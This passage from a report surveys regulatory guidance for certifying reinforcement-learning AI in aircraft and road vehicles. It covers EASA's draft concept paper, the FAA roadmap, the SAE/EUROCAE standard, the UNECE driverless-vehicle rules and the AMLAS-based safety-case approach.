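EASA has gone further in its technical guidance, releasing a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI in June 2026. EASA (2026) says the draft adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which people may have little or no chance to intervene in real time. A rocket lander or an aircraft that flies itself would be in that category. The consultation ended on 12 August. The second issue, from 2024, covered only machine learning in systems that assist or work with people, and EASA stated in it that it was not yet definitive guidance. Developers can therefore use the new draft to see what EASA may ask for, but not as a settled route to approval.

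The United States has less specific guidance. The Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* requires evidence that AI is safe before it is used in aviation. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting and may become less safe than it was originally. In-context reinforcement learning does not fit neatly into either group because the agent's weights stay fixed while it keeps learning, so a certificate for the weights alone would not cover everything the agent might learn to do in operation.

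SAE International and EUROCAE are also preparing a joint industry standard for machine learning in aircraft systems. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date. EUROCAE also lists a separate draft on reinforcement learning, meant to identify gaps in that standard, with a target date of June 2027.

### Road vehicles and the safety case

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems in road vehicles on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules require manufacturers to run a safety management system, to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and to monitor their vehicles after deployment (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Manufacturers must also write a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous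 Vehicles* (2026) defines as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market.

The rules rely more on that argument and on monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks. They are technology neutral, as Siddartha Khastgir explains in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). A manufacturer could therefore presumably use a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but would have to work out for itself what evidence such a controller needs.

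*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) offers a possible template. It adapts AMLAS, an existing method for building safety arguments about machine learning, so that developers can develop the argument iteratively as they train and test an agent. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding. If that vehicle had a transformer memory, its developers would also need evidence about what the memory retains, for how long, and how the vehicle behaves once information is lost.
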